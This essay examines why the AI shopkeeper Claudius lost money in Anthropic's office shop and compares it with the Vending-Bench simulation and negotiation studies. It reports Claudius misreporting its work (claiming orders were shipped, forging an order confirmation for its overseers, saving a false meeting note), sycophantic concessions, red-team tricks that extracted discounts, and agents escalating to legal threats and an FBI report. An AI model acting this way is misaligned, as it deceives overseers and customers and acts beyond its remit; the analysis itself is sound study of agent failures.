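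Even without payment links, Claudius could have asked customers to pay by Venmo before it placed an order, although nobody has said whether it could see the payments arrive. The late payment was therefore partly a fault of the scaffolding. But prepayment would not have made the cubes profitable. If Claudius sells a $66 cube for $50, it loses $16 no matter when the customer pays, and an efficient pre-order service increases the total loss by making these sales more frequent.

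### The case against the model

The argument for blaming the model is that Claudius had been told to make a profit and could have checked its costs. It could search the web, as it did for Chocomel, and ask the wholesaler for a price at no charge. A new employee who quoted a price for forty cubes without looking up the cost would not easily be excused because no checklist required it. The Irn-Bru and Coke Zero cases strengthen the argument, because each time a customer told Claudius the key fact and it did nothing useful with it.

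Later experience gives this view some support. Backlund says on Latent Space that Claudius, now running on a newer Sonnet model, is generally better at avoiding prices that are too low and has less need of a second agent to supervise it. This suggests that the trained model matters, but the tools and instructions changed too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new model.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison from outside the project. In the study, language models bargained over real products such as cars, electronic devices and houses, with one model as the buyer and another as the seller. The seller's instructions gave the wholesale cost and ruled out any deal below it. Nine models played both roles, and the buyers' budgets ranged from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest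 budget, any price the buyer could afford meant a loss for the seller, so the only correct move was to refuse a deal.

With the same instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini each accepted below-cost deals less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.75 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 and 7.91 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the buyer's budget was below cost, the Qwen model's rate was almost 18.5 per cent. GPT-3.5 also sold readily, much as Claudius did. It closed more deals than most of the other models but on thin margins, and GPT-4.1 earned about 13 times as much in total. So a weak model can sell at a loss even when it has been given the cost and told not to sell below it.

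### The case against the scaffolding

The same results can also support the opposite argument. Even the worst model in the experiment refused to sell below cost more than nine times in ten, while TIME reports that Claudius sold most of its cubes at a loss. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap is very large. Every seller Zhu and colleagues tested could see the cost and had an explicit rule against selling below it. Phase one's published instructions contain no such rule, and the later change to the inventory system implies that Claudius couldn't always see what it had paid. Since models much weaker than Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly avoided the mistake when they had both the cost and the rule, not having them looks like a large part of Claudius's problem.

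That inference has gaps. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a Claude model. They also didn't run the sellers without the cost or the rule, so their results don't show how much either contributed. Each seller had one short negotiation over one product, with another model as the buyer, whereas Claudius served an office full of people for weeks.

The last difference may point to a weakness in the scaffolding. Backlund and Petersson built the first version of the shop in about three days, largely by reusing the code from Vending-Bench and replacing the simulated parts. They designed it to sell snacks from the fridge and didn't expect customers to request special orders on Slack. So when Claudius quoted a price for a cube, it had no tool for the job, such as an order form or quote sheet that showed the cost next to the price.

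It was also doing many such jobs at once. Backlund describes a single agent jumping between perhaps ten Slack conversations, each about a different product and at a different stage of research. A human clerk would start to mix up the orders too. Better models still have this difficulty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Petersson, who doubts that humans could now do much better at the vending business but admits that an agent "gets a bit overwhelmed" when people ask for a hundred things in parallel. If that was still true in June 2026, handling so many requests at once was probably a serious handicap in spring 2025.

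It is fairest to blame both Claudius and its scaffolding for the pricing of the cubes. Claudius should have looked up the cost before its first quote, and its success with Chocomel shows that it could have. The scaffolding made the mistake easy to repeat because it didn't keep the cost displayed or require a check. Claudius is more to blame for Irn-Bru and Coke Zero, because customers had told it about the $100 offer and the fridge of free Coke Zero.

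## Discounts and giveaways: why Claudius kept saying yes

Customers on Slack often talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away some items for free. A competent manager sometimes gives discounts too, to clear old stock or make up for a late order, but knows what each one costs and what the shop gets for it. Anthropic reports no case in which Claudius asked for anything in return.

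### How customers got their discounts

According to Anthropic, employees cajoled Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, and many other people then used those discounts to bring down their own quotes. Suppose Claudius quotes a customer $40 for a special order. The customer then hears that a colleague has 25 per cent off, complains, and pays $30. By then the shop may already have bought the goods. It had no ready way to collect payment in advance, so refusing the discount could have left it with something nobody else wanted.

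Kevin Troy told TIME that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as "It's not fair for him to get the discount code and not me." Two people who buy the same snack should normally pay the same price, but Claudius could have achieved that by withdrawing the first code. Issuing a second one gave the next customer another precedent to cite.

Lewis-Kraus writes that employees made up some of the discount codes and that one employee got 100 per cent off. An ordinary online shop checks each code against a list and rejects any that isn't on it. None of the five tools Anthropic described kept such a list, so Claudius apparently had to judge a code by reading it in a message. An invented code would then look much like a real one that had dropped out of Claudius's context window.

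Customers could invent promises in the same way. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, says in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that one of his team members tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming it had previously committed to a discount. CBS News adds that such scams were common in the early days, but doesn't date this one. If it cost the shop $200 in cash during phase one, it would account for nearly the whole reported loss, and the remainder would be too small to cover the losses on the cubes. Either it happened later, or much of the $200 was profit that the shop would otherwise have made.

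Researchers told TIME that Claudius gave items away frequently. The free goods ranged from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. If the full cost of a cube were $66, the invented figure used earlier, the shop would need to sell 66 snacks at a profit of $1 each to pay for one free cube.

### Twenty-five per cent off for nearly everyone

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. One of them questioned this, pointing out that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". A staff discount is affordable in a department store because most shoppers aren't staff and pay the full price. In this shop, only one customer in a hundred did. If everyone bought the same amount as before, takings would fall by

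0.99 × 25% = 24.75%

which is almost the same as cutting every price by a quarter.

A 25 per cent discount cuts profit by much more than 25 per cent. If an item costs the shop $7 and sells for $10, the gross margin is 30 per cent and the profit is $3.00. With the discount, the item sells for $7.50 and the profit is $0.50, so Claudius would have to sell six to earn what it used to earn on one. If *m* is the gross margin and *d* the discount, both as shares of the old price, sales have to rise by a factor of *m* ÷ (*m* − *d*) to keep profit the same.

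| Gross margin before the discount | Profit on a $10 item at full price | Profit with 25% off | Sales needed to earn the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.00 | −$0.50 | No number is enough |
| 25% | $2.50 | $0.00 | No number is enough |
| 30% | $3.00 | $0.50 | 6 times as many |
| 40% | $4.00 | $1.50 | 2.7 times as many |
| 50% | $5.00 | $2.50 | Twice as many |

Anthropic hasn't published phase one's margins, but TIME reports that the codes led Claudius to sell various products at a loss, so some of its sales belong in the top row. Claudius could not realistically have sold six times as much with one small fridge and one office of customers. Each extra restocking trip would also have added labour costs, which the table leaves out.

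Claudius could have kept the discount at no cost by raising its list prices by about a third. A $3.00 drink would go up to $3.99, employees would pay $2.99, and the average customer would still pay $3.00. Shops often do this, but Anthropic doesn't report that Claudius tried it.

### The relapse

Claudius's reply to the employee began "You make an excellent point!" and mentioned both opportunities and challenges. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its pricing and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

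Claudius's agreement is weaker evidence that it understood the problem than it seems. It agreed with this employee that the discounts were a bad idea, but it also agreed with other employees that they should get a discount. Each time, it gave the answer the person was pressing for, so its promise to end discounts may have been another concession.

Claudius may have forgotten the new policy. After a few days of other messages, the announcement could have dropped out of its context window without Claudius saving it to its notes. If the policy was missing from the text the model received just before it offered the next code, forgetting would be enough to explain the relapse. Anthropic hasn't published that text, though it does say that learning and memory were "substantial challenges".

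Alternatively, Claudius may never have treated the announcement as binding. Human managers usually end a discount with an action, such as taking down the sign or cancelling the code in the till, but Claudius may have had nothing to cancel. A language model might naturally end a conversation about pricing by writing a plan, and that plan needn't affect what it writes to the next customer. One could test this by placing the announcement in the context window and having a customer ask for a code without giving a reason. If Claudius granted such requests as often as before, the announcement had no effect even when Claudius could see it.

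Alternatively, Claudius may have given the policy some weight, but given more to each new customer's appeal. The customer was complaining of unfairness, while one more exception would cost perhaps a dollar or two and nobody was discussing the shop's accounts. If this is right, Claudius would have refused customers who merely asked for a discount but given a code to those who kept arguing, probably with a remark about making an exception. Troy's account of the appeals to fairness fits this explanation best, but nobody has reported how customers fared when they gave no reason.

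A fix might not reveal whether Claudius forgot the policy or didn't treat it as binding. Putting the policy in the system prompt would keep Claudius from forgetting it, and might also make the model more likely to treat it as binding.

### Was Claude trained to be too helpful?

Anthropic speculated that helpfulness training made Claude too willing to grant requests, and gave discounts as its example. That explanation fits best with the idea that Claude gave each new customer more weight than the policy. In December 2025 Anthropic still only suspected that the training was to blame, and compared the models' business decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice. Neither post reports an experiment that tests whether the training was the cause.

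The proposed mechanism is at least well known. Companies train assistants partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer and rewarding the model for producing the preferred kind. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that assistants trained this way tend to tell users what they want to hear, partly because people favour agreeable answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites this work in suggesting that such a model might concede too early in a negotiation, even if it could work out that it should hold firm. The paper, too, offers this only as a possible explanation.

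In an ordinary chat, a model is supposed to serve the person writing to it. But a shop's customers want low prices, which conflicts with the shop's interest in profit. In phase one, only a sentence or two of the system prompt addressed that interest. A model that treated each customer as its user would agree to discounts and giveaways much as Claudius did.

But Claudius didn't say yes to everything. Lewis-Kraus reports that one employee asked for browser cookies to eat, Everclear (a very strong grain alcohol) and meth, and another asked about broadswords and flails. Claudius politely refused the weapons, saying "Medieval weapons aren't suitable for a vending machine!" Lewis-Kraus doesn't make clear whether it also turned down the cookies and the Everclear. Daniel Freeman of Anthropic confirmed to TIME that it refused to sell meth, and Anthropic says it also denied requests for instructions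 on making harmful substances.

These refusals rule out the crudest version of the hypothesis, that Claude can't disappoint anyone. They are compatible with a more careful version, in which training makes the model say yes by default but also teaches it to refuse certain dangerous requests. Under this version, Claudius refused requests for drugs but agreed to discounts because its training had only taught it to refuse the former.

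Forgetting could also explain the contrast. The model's aversion to selling meth came from training and was present in every conversation, but the policy on discount codes existed only in messages and perhaps in a note. Refusing to sell drugs is also an easier decision, since no quantity is acceptable, while a small discount is sometimes good business. So the refusals show that Claudius could resist pressure from customers, but they don't explain why it gave in on discounts.

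The broadswords are a slightly better test because Claudius gave a commercial reason for refusing. It told a willing customer that they didn't suit the shop. But a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and Claudius may have refused because they were weapons.

### Model sellers and persuasive buyers

Controlled experiments can exclude memory and office jokes as factors. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents running on the same model negotiate the sale of a car. The agents had to agree on ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each had private preferences among them. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal contract. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, varying which side received a ranked summary of what the other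 wanted.

Model sellers who knew what the buyer wanted most didn't charge for it, though they should have been able to. When neither side had the summary, sellers averaged 0.446 and buyers 0.650. When only the seller had it, the seller's average fell to 0.402 and the buyer's rose to 0.719. The seller's fall is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, but the buyer's gain is less likely to be. The sellers' written reasoning showed that they understood the buyers' priorities, but they moved their offers towards those priorities without getting much in return.

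When buyers and sellers disagreed on features such as the interior or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the type of car or the interior didn't get a higher price in return. This looks a lot like Claudius, which could discuss the drawbacks of its discounts and then offer them anyway.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried a remedy, making both agents write down what they would give and what they would ask for before every offer. Among agents that knew each other's preferences, the seller's average rose only from 0.440 to 0.463, about one standard error, while the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's suggestion of "structured reflection" for Claudius, although a rule against discount codes is much simpler to follow than a plan for trading ten terms.

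Helpfulness training alone can't explain the experiment's results. Buyers and sellers ran on the same model, with the same training, yet sellers tended to give buyers what they thought buyers wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they thought sellers wanted. The role must matter too, perhaps because models learn from a great deal of text in which sellers are polite to customers. Helpfulness training might still make a model in a service job, as Claudius was, more accommodating.

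*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) is also evidence that helpfulness training doesn't affect all models the same way. It found that some models favour one side of a negotiation regardless of the situation, but the side differs between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini consistently leaned towards the buyer, while its GPT-4.1-nano mostly leaned towards the seller. If helpfulness training always made assistants soft on customers, both should lean towards the buyer.

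Further training can make a model bargain harder. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with a budget of $56 buying a beauty product listed at $70. Before the extra training, it opened at $50 and jumped to $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60. Afterwards it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and got the seller to lower the price. The example supports Anthropic's view that companies could train models for business. But it doesn't show that the wish to please caused the original weakness, because the untrained model had mistakenly treated its maximum budget as a target.

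Good sellers also make concessions. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful sellers started far above cost, lowered their prices in measured steps over several rounds, and still closed nearly all the deals they could. Claudius often had no room to do this. Its first quotes for the cubes could already be below cost, and any discount then increased the loss.

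All these buyers were language models, and Claudius's human customers were probably harder to deal with. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) gave model buyers different emotions and found that angry ones drew fairly steep concessions from sellers, but 87.19 per cent of their negotiations ended in rejection and only 0.39 per cent in a deal. Happy buyers made more deals but won smaller concessions. An Anthropic employee could push Claudius hard for a discount for fun and then cheerfully accept it.

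### Customers who wanted it to fail

That playfulness is part of the rival explanation, that the setting and the scaffolding were to blame. On this view, Anthropic put an agent with no discount policy in front of people who enjoyed making it misbehave, and the result was predictable. Willison had wondered whether the staff could be trusted not to trick the machine, and concluded "Evidently not!" Anthropic later described its employees' tricks as a form of red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

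Persistent testers can make even a fairly firm shopkeeper look weak. Suppose Claudius refused 95 per cent of unjustified requests, with each attempt independent of the others. Someone who tried 20 times would still have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Few people would ask a human cashier 20 times for a deal on a bag of crisps, but asking an AI repeatedly on Slack takes little effort and isn't very embarrassing. Once one person succeeded, everyone else could also cite that as a precedent.

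The customers' skill may matter less than their persistence. Zhu and colleagues found that the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points when they changed the buyer and kept GPT-3.5 as the seller, but by up to 14.9 points when they changed the seller and kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer. This suggests looking first at the seller to explain the discounts, although the model buyers in their study didn't forge discount codes or invent earlier promises.

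Claudius also lacked the limits that protect an ordinary shop assistant. Many shops let a cashier take a little off the price but require a manager's approval for more. The system prompt made Claudius the owner, so it needed nobody's permission to give a discount. A supervisor would have helped only if it was stricter than Claudius, and the AI chief executive in phase two approved most requests for leniency. Checkout software that blocked any price below cost would have been more reliable, because customers couldn't have got around it by appealing to fairness.

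Some of Claudius's concessions are easier to excuse than others, given the limits it lacked. Without a list of valid codes or a record of promises, even a careful manager might honour a plausible fake, though not one for 100 per cent off. The employee discount is harder to excuse because a customer had explained the problem, the arithmetic was easy, and Claudius had announced the right decision. The fault was mostly the model's if it still had the policy in view, but partly the scaffolding's if it had forgotten.

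The behaviour does not seem to depend on Anthropic's staff, since reporters at The Wall Street Journal later talked Claudius into dropping all its prices to zero, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. But the reporters were also testing Claudius, and nobody has published a trial with customers who only wanted to buy snacks.

Anthropic reports that better prompts eventually curbed the unwise discounts, which suggests that the missing instructions had contributed to them. But by then Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

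## Taking payment and keeping true records

A shopkeeper has to collect the money for each sale and record it. An ordinary till does most of this automatically, sending card payments to the shop's bank account and printing the amount. Claudius had to do part of the job by writing messages, so it could make mistakes in details that a till handles for a cashier. Anthropic reports that Claudius took payment through Venmo but "for a time" told customers to pay into an account it had hallucinated.

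### The wrong Venmo account

Claudius's Venmo account seems to have been an afterthought. Backlund says on Latent Space that Claudius got it because of the unplanned special orders. Someone buying crisps could check out at the iPad, but someone waiting for a special order was more likely to ask Claudius on Slack how to pay. A wrong account name therefore probably disrupted mainly payments for special orders.

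Lewis-Kraus, by contrast, writes that Claudius made payments to the invented account, which contributed to its cash-flow problems. Anthropic's version, in which the shop failed to receive money, is more likely because Claudius couldn't spend money without a human.

Neither account gives the amount lost, which may have been zero. If nobody held the invented username, the payments would have failed, and customers would presumably have asked for the right one. If it belonged to a stranger, that person would have received the payments, and the shop would have lost the money unless customers paid again. Anthropic doesn't say which happened, how many customers tried to pay, or how long the error lasted.

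### How a model makes up an account name

TIME describes hallucination as language models confidently asserting false information. They sound confident because of how they write. A model produces its reply one word fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Suppose Claudius has written "Please send $12 on Venmo to @". An account name has to come next, because that's what follows such phrases in the text the model learned from. If the shop's real account name is in the context window, the model will most likely copy it. If it isn't, the model tends to make up a name that looks right, perhaps from "claudius", "vending" and "andon". The invented name reads as smoothly as the real one would. Claudius could have written "I'll check the account and get back to you" instead, but only before it started the sentence.

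This general mechanism is only a likely explanation of what Claudius did. The published part of the system prompt contains no Venmo account, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the real one was in Claudius's notes or recent messages when it gave out the wrong one. Anthropic mentions a single invented account, and a model that made up a new one for each customer would probably have produced several. This is weak evidence that Claudius invented the account once and then copied it from its own earlier messages.

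The scaffolding could fix this by storing the account name and adding it to every payment request. Claudius would decide whom to charge and how much, but would never type the account name. A payment link, which Anthropic added later, has the same effect, as would a printed code on the fridge. Putting the account name in the system prompt would help less, because Claudius would still have to type it and could get it wrong.

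A competent manager would also have compared sales with receipts. If special orders came to $90 in a week and only $50 arrived, either some customers hadn't paid or there was a problem with the payment account. If Claudius could see payments arrive, it should have noticed the missing money even if no customer complained.

### When a note is wrong

Even an accurate note can go out of date. If Claudius records a balance of $640 on Monday, spends $200 on Tuesday and doesn't update the note, on Thursday it will plan as if it still had $640.

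Software can catch some mistakes about money, such as a purchase the shop can't afford, but it didn't stop Claudius from spending nearly all its cash. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius once tried to buy five items at about $500 each and got an error because its account didn't hold $2,500. It had around $1,600, so it bought three and left itself with roughly $100. This probably happened after phase one, because the shop began that phase with about $1,000 and its balance fell from there.

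A note can also be false from the start. Claudius might write something untrue in a message and save it as a note. Once the message drops out of the context window, only the note is left, and it looks just like a note about something that really happened. If the model reads the note later, it has no obvious reason to doubt it and treats it as evidence.

Only some of these steps are on record for Claudius. The best-documented case is a meeting with Anthropic's security staff on 1 April 2025 that never took place.

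| Step | Invented Venmo account | Invented security meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius produces the false detail | Reported | Reported |
| It saves the detail in its notes | Not reported | Reported |
| It reads the note back later | Not reported | Not reported |
| It tells people the false detail | Reported | Reported |

The gap in the third row matters because an unread note can't mislead anyone later. Backlund says that agents in the simulation kept adding notes but rarely looked anything up. If Claudius did the same, its notes, true or false, had less effect than they could have. But a false note can still affect the next few replies even if Claudius never reopens it, because the text enters the context window when the model writes it.

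A message log that the program keeps and the model can't edit would be a better record. Claudius could search it to check whether a conversation took place before relying on it. None of the five tools Anthropic lists can search such a log.

### A confirmation that Claudius wrote itself

Backlund says that when customers asked about an order, Claudius would tell them it was on its way, even if it hadn't yet contacted the supplier. When he and Petersson confronted it about one such order and asked for the confirmation, Claudius wrote itself an email that looked like an order confirmation and forwarded it to them. Backlund doesn't date the incident, which may have happened after phase one.

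He was reluctant to call this outright deception, because he saw no clear bad intention and thought Claudius was trying to justify something it had already said. Labenz, the host, thought it was getting pretty close to deception. The mechanism that explains a made-up account name explains this less well, because Claudius had to produce a document, send it to itself and present it as somebody else's, all after being asked directly whether the order existed.

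The scaffolding contributed to both problems. Phase one had no customer-management software to track orders, so Claudius may have had no reliable way to look up an order's status. The email tool also let it write to its own address. Even so, Claudius should have said when it couldn't find an order instead of forging a record.

### 31 March to 1 April

The invented security meeting came at the end of phase one's strangest episode. The published accounts agree on the outline but differ on some details and on what came first.

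It may have started with an argument about manners. Backlund says Claudius wrote to him in formal business language and objected that his very brief, Slack-style replies were unprofessional. Lewis-Kraus adds that several customers had complained about unfulfilled orders, and that Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management about the "concerning behavior" of the employee who was supposed to be helping.

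In Anthropic's account, the episode began on the afternoon of 31 March, when Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius responded angrily and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". It also claimed to have phoned Andon Labs' main office to complain. Backlund replied that it seemed to have hallucinated the call, since "we don't have a main office even". That night, Claudius said it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in The Simpsons, to sign the original contract.

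By the morning of 1 April, Claudius was telling customers that it would deliver their orders in person. It wrote to one employee that it was at the vending machine, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie", and would be there until 10:30. Logan Graham said on CBS News that an employee had only wanted to check on an order. Petersson says Claudius carried the human role over from the argument with Backlund into the conversations it was having with customers at the same time.

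Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Petersson recalls that Claudius insisted it was a real person and became quite hostile. It then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its email tool couldn't send real email, so the team presumably never got them.

Petersson says that one employee, by now very uncomfortable, asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. It wasn't, but Claudius took up the idea. Its notes soon contained an account of the invented meeting, which Petersson remembers as a kind of transcript. In it, Anthropic's security staff told Claudius that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees, apologised and went back to running the shop.

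Petersson thinks the episode lasted more than 36 hours. By Anthropic's dates, it lasted slightly less than that at most, but he may also have been counting the earlier argument about tone.

### A false note that ended the trouble

Anthropic says it isn't clear how Claudius recovered. Petersson, speaking as a non-expert, guesses that the text of the imaginary meeting happened to cancel the effect of everything before it. He was struck by how suddenly Claudius went back to normal.

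The note may have given Claudius a way to stop claiming to be human without contradicting its earlier messages. If someone had tampered with Claudius, it could have sincerely claimed to own a blazer and still be a computer program. Backlund has noticed that Claudius often makes up a story and then looks for a way out of it. It once mentioned a friend it had met at a conference on international snacks. When employees suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, Claudius said that it and the friend had only chatted briefly and that it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. As with the security meeting, it added to the story rather than admit it was false.

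The false note seems to have helped Claudius, at least for the moment. But it also left a false accusation in the shop's records that Anthropic had tampered with Claudius for fun, and Claudius would have seen that accusation if it had read the note a month later.

### What set it off?

Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, but it admits that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius discovered some of them. Its one example is that Claudius was communicating through Slack, not email as its instructions had said.

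That could explain the argument about manners. A four-word reply is normal on Slack but can seem rude in answer to a formal business email. If Claudius took Backlund's messages for emails, its first complaint was fairly reasonable. But the mistake doesn't explain why Claudius invented Sarah or the phone call. The setup also hid that Andon Labs was the wholesaler, but nobody reports that the argument involved wholesalers.

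The system prompt may have contributed by giving Claudius a name, an email address, a home office and a business to own. In training text, a business owner who complains to a contractor is nearly always a human, who can phone an office or sign a contract in person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory that fits this. A model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Anthropic's short web summary, *The persona selection model*, cites the blazer message as an example of an AI describing itself as human. On this theory, a night of arguing about contracts could have shifted Claudius from the Assistant towards an indignant shop owner. But the theory is a general account of why AI assistants behave like people, and it doesn't identify the trigger on 31 March.

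The same system prompt also counts against this explanation, because it called the model a digital agent. Some of the other inventions may have filled gaps in the prompt, since the published excerpt doesn't include the names of Andon Labs' staff or its street address. Petersson suspects that Evergreen Terrace came up because it appears so often on the internet. But the blazer claim contradicted the prompt, unless the instructions had somehow dropped out of Claudius's context window. That makes it a clearer fault of the model than the Venmo account.

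The length of the run may also have contributed to the hallucinations. Anthropic treats the episode as a sign that models are unpredictable when they work with a lot of accumulated text, and Andon Labs had seen similar breakdowns in its simulation. TIME reports the hope that longer context windows will make hallucinations less frequent. Longer windows would keep a true account name available to the model for longer, but they would also retain invented details such as Sarah. Backlund also says that very full context windows caused the problems in models at the time, so more room might have made things worse.

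The customers seem the least likely cause. They did a lot to confuse Claudius in phase one, but nobody reports that a prank started this episode, and Petersson says Andon Labs hadn't planned a joke for 1 April. The date probably explains how the episode ended better than it explains why it began the day before.

Anthropic could test some of these explanations by replaying the messages with Slack described correctly, without the name and the home office, or with the earlier conversation cut. It could also examine the model's internal activity. Its research on "persona vectors" has identified patterns of activity in a model's network that control character traits, and it counts making up facts as an unwanted personality change. Anthropic has not published this kind of analysis for the night Claudius claimed to be human.

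### Did it cost the shop anything?

No published account shows that the episode added to the shop's loss, though it falls within the five weeks covered by Anthropic's chart of net value. Customers may have cancelled orders, or Claudius may have neglected the stock while it argued, but nobody reports either. Andon Labs kept filling the fridge. According to Lewis-Kraus, customers were complaining about missing orders before the argument began, so the episode can't explain those complaints.

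The mistake could have been expensive in a shop where Claudius had more power. Backlund says Claudius told him their business agreement was over and that it would look for another company to do the physical work, and he thinks it could have found one. Claudius would then have replaced a contractor that was doing its job, partly because of a conversation that never happened.

### Who let the false details through?

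The model wrote every false detail described here, but the scaffolding determined who saw them. People at Andon Labs could block emails to outsiders. Petersson recalls a blocked email in which Claudius wrote to someone at MIT that it had a budget of $1 million and wanted to stock its vending machine with state-of-the-art language-processing algorithms. Messages to customers on Slack apparently had no such check, so customers received the wrong Venmo account and the promise of personal delivery.

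It was reasonable not to have a person approve every Slack message, since the experiment was meant to find out whether a model could work without one. But a program could easily have blocked messages that gave any payment account except the shop's own, or that said an order was on its way before a supplier had confirmed it. Shops don't normally expect staff to write out the account details for each sale. The Venmo error was therefore partly the fault of the model, which made up the account, and partly the fault of the scaffolding, which let customers receive it.

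A claim to be standing by the fridge in a blazer is harder to catch with a simple rule. A second model could have read each message before it went out, and Andon Labs later experimented with having a trusted model edit or block replies. The company could also have restarted Claudius with a clean context window on the first evening. Backlund says on Latent Space that code reused from the simulation made the agent hard to restart. That difficulty may have prolonged the episode, though neither founder says whether they tried a restart. The builders had already told the model that it was a digital agent, so it's hard to blame them for not adding a filter in case it claimed otherwise.

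## Simulated shops: changing the model and keeping the scaffolding

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, comes closest to testing the effect of changing only the model, because every model gets the same instructions, tools and starting money. Andon Labs published it in February 2025, a few weeks before the office shop opened.

### How the simulated business works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots. It looks up products with a search engine, emails wholesalers, and waits a few days for each delivery. A second agent, acting as the person at the machine, fills the slots, collects the cash and sets the prices. Each use of a tool advances the clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which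 Backlund and Petersson average over five runs.

In the standard setup, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. To compensate, it can save information without limit in three places: a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts, and a database it can search by meaning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' emails, using facts about real suppliers from the web. The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a normal price (the reference price), the number sold per day at that price (the base sales), and the price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. In its simplest form, the calculation amounts to

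sales = base sales × (1 − elasticity × fraction above the reference price)

Suppose a drink costs the shop $1.00 a can and sells ten cans a day at its reference price of $2.00, with an elasticity of 1.5. If the shop raises the price by 20 per cent to $2.40, sales fall by 30 per cent to seven cans, and daily profit falls from $10.00 to $9.80. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and range of products, adds random noise, and caps sales at the number of cans in the slot.

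### The first results

These are some of the results from February 2025, all from models that have since been replaced.

| Who ran the business | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| One human, one run | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
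| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about six times as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same company. The scaffolding was identical, so switching to a better model can clearly be enough to save a failing business. In its best run, Sonnet tracked the average daily sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier. But in that run it also kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from its storeroom.

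GPT-4o mini's result most resembles Claudius's. It sold more items than the human but made less money, because its prices were too low. The paper doesn't report that GPT-4o mini sold below cost, as Claudius did, but the result shows that a model can underprice its goods even when no customer asks for a discount or appeals to its sense of fairness.

The human made money, despite having no prior knowledge of the task, working through a chat interface with the same tools for five hours. They haggled with wholesalers and stocked a wide variety of products to see what sold, but missed the weekend pattern. When asked about the models' bankruptcies, they thought it very unlikely that they would ever go bankrupt themselves. One run by one person is weak evidence, but it's the closest anyone came to testing a human in Claudius's job with Claudius's tools.

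The paper has no score for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic used in the office. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is the nearest substitute, but the gap between Sonnet's and Haiku's scores is a reason not to assume that related models perform alike. A newer model can also do worse, as in September 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5 in the second version of the simulation.

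Backlund and Petersson also varied the setting, using GPT-4o mini. Raising the daily fee to $5 ended every run within 100 days. Removing the fee didn't increase sales, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day when it had no fee to pay.

### A late delivery and a call to the FBI

Most failed runs began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery. The wholesaler confirmed an order and gave an expected date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to put them in the machine. The goods often didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The models tended to conclude that something had gone badly wrong and start solving a problem that didn't exist, where a person would have checked again in the afternoon.

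Gemini 1.5 Pro concluded that it was almost out of money when it still had about half left. OpenAI's o3-mini began writing out its next actions instead of calling the tools to carry them out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats with shorter and shorter deadlines. It eventually gave one second's notice and demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order.

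Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run is the best known. The model failed to stock the machine and wrongly believed that ten days without a sale would end the business. It searched for an emergency contact, wrote to an executive team that didn't exist, and announced that the business was closing. The simulation had no way to close the business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. Sonnet took this for theft and reported an "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

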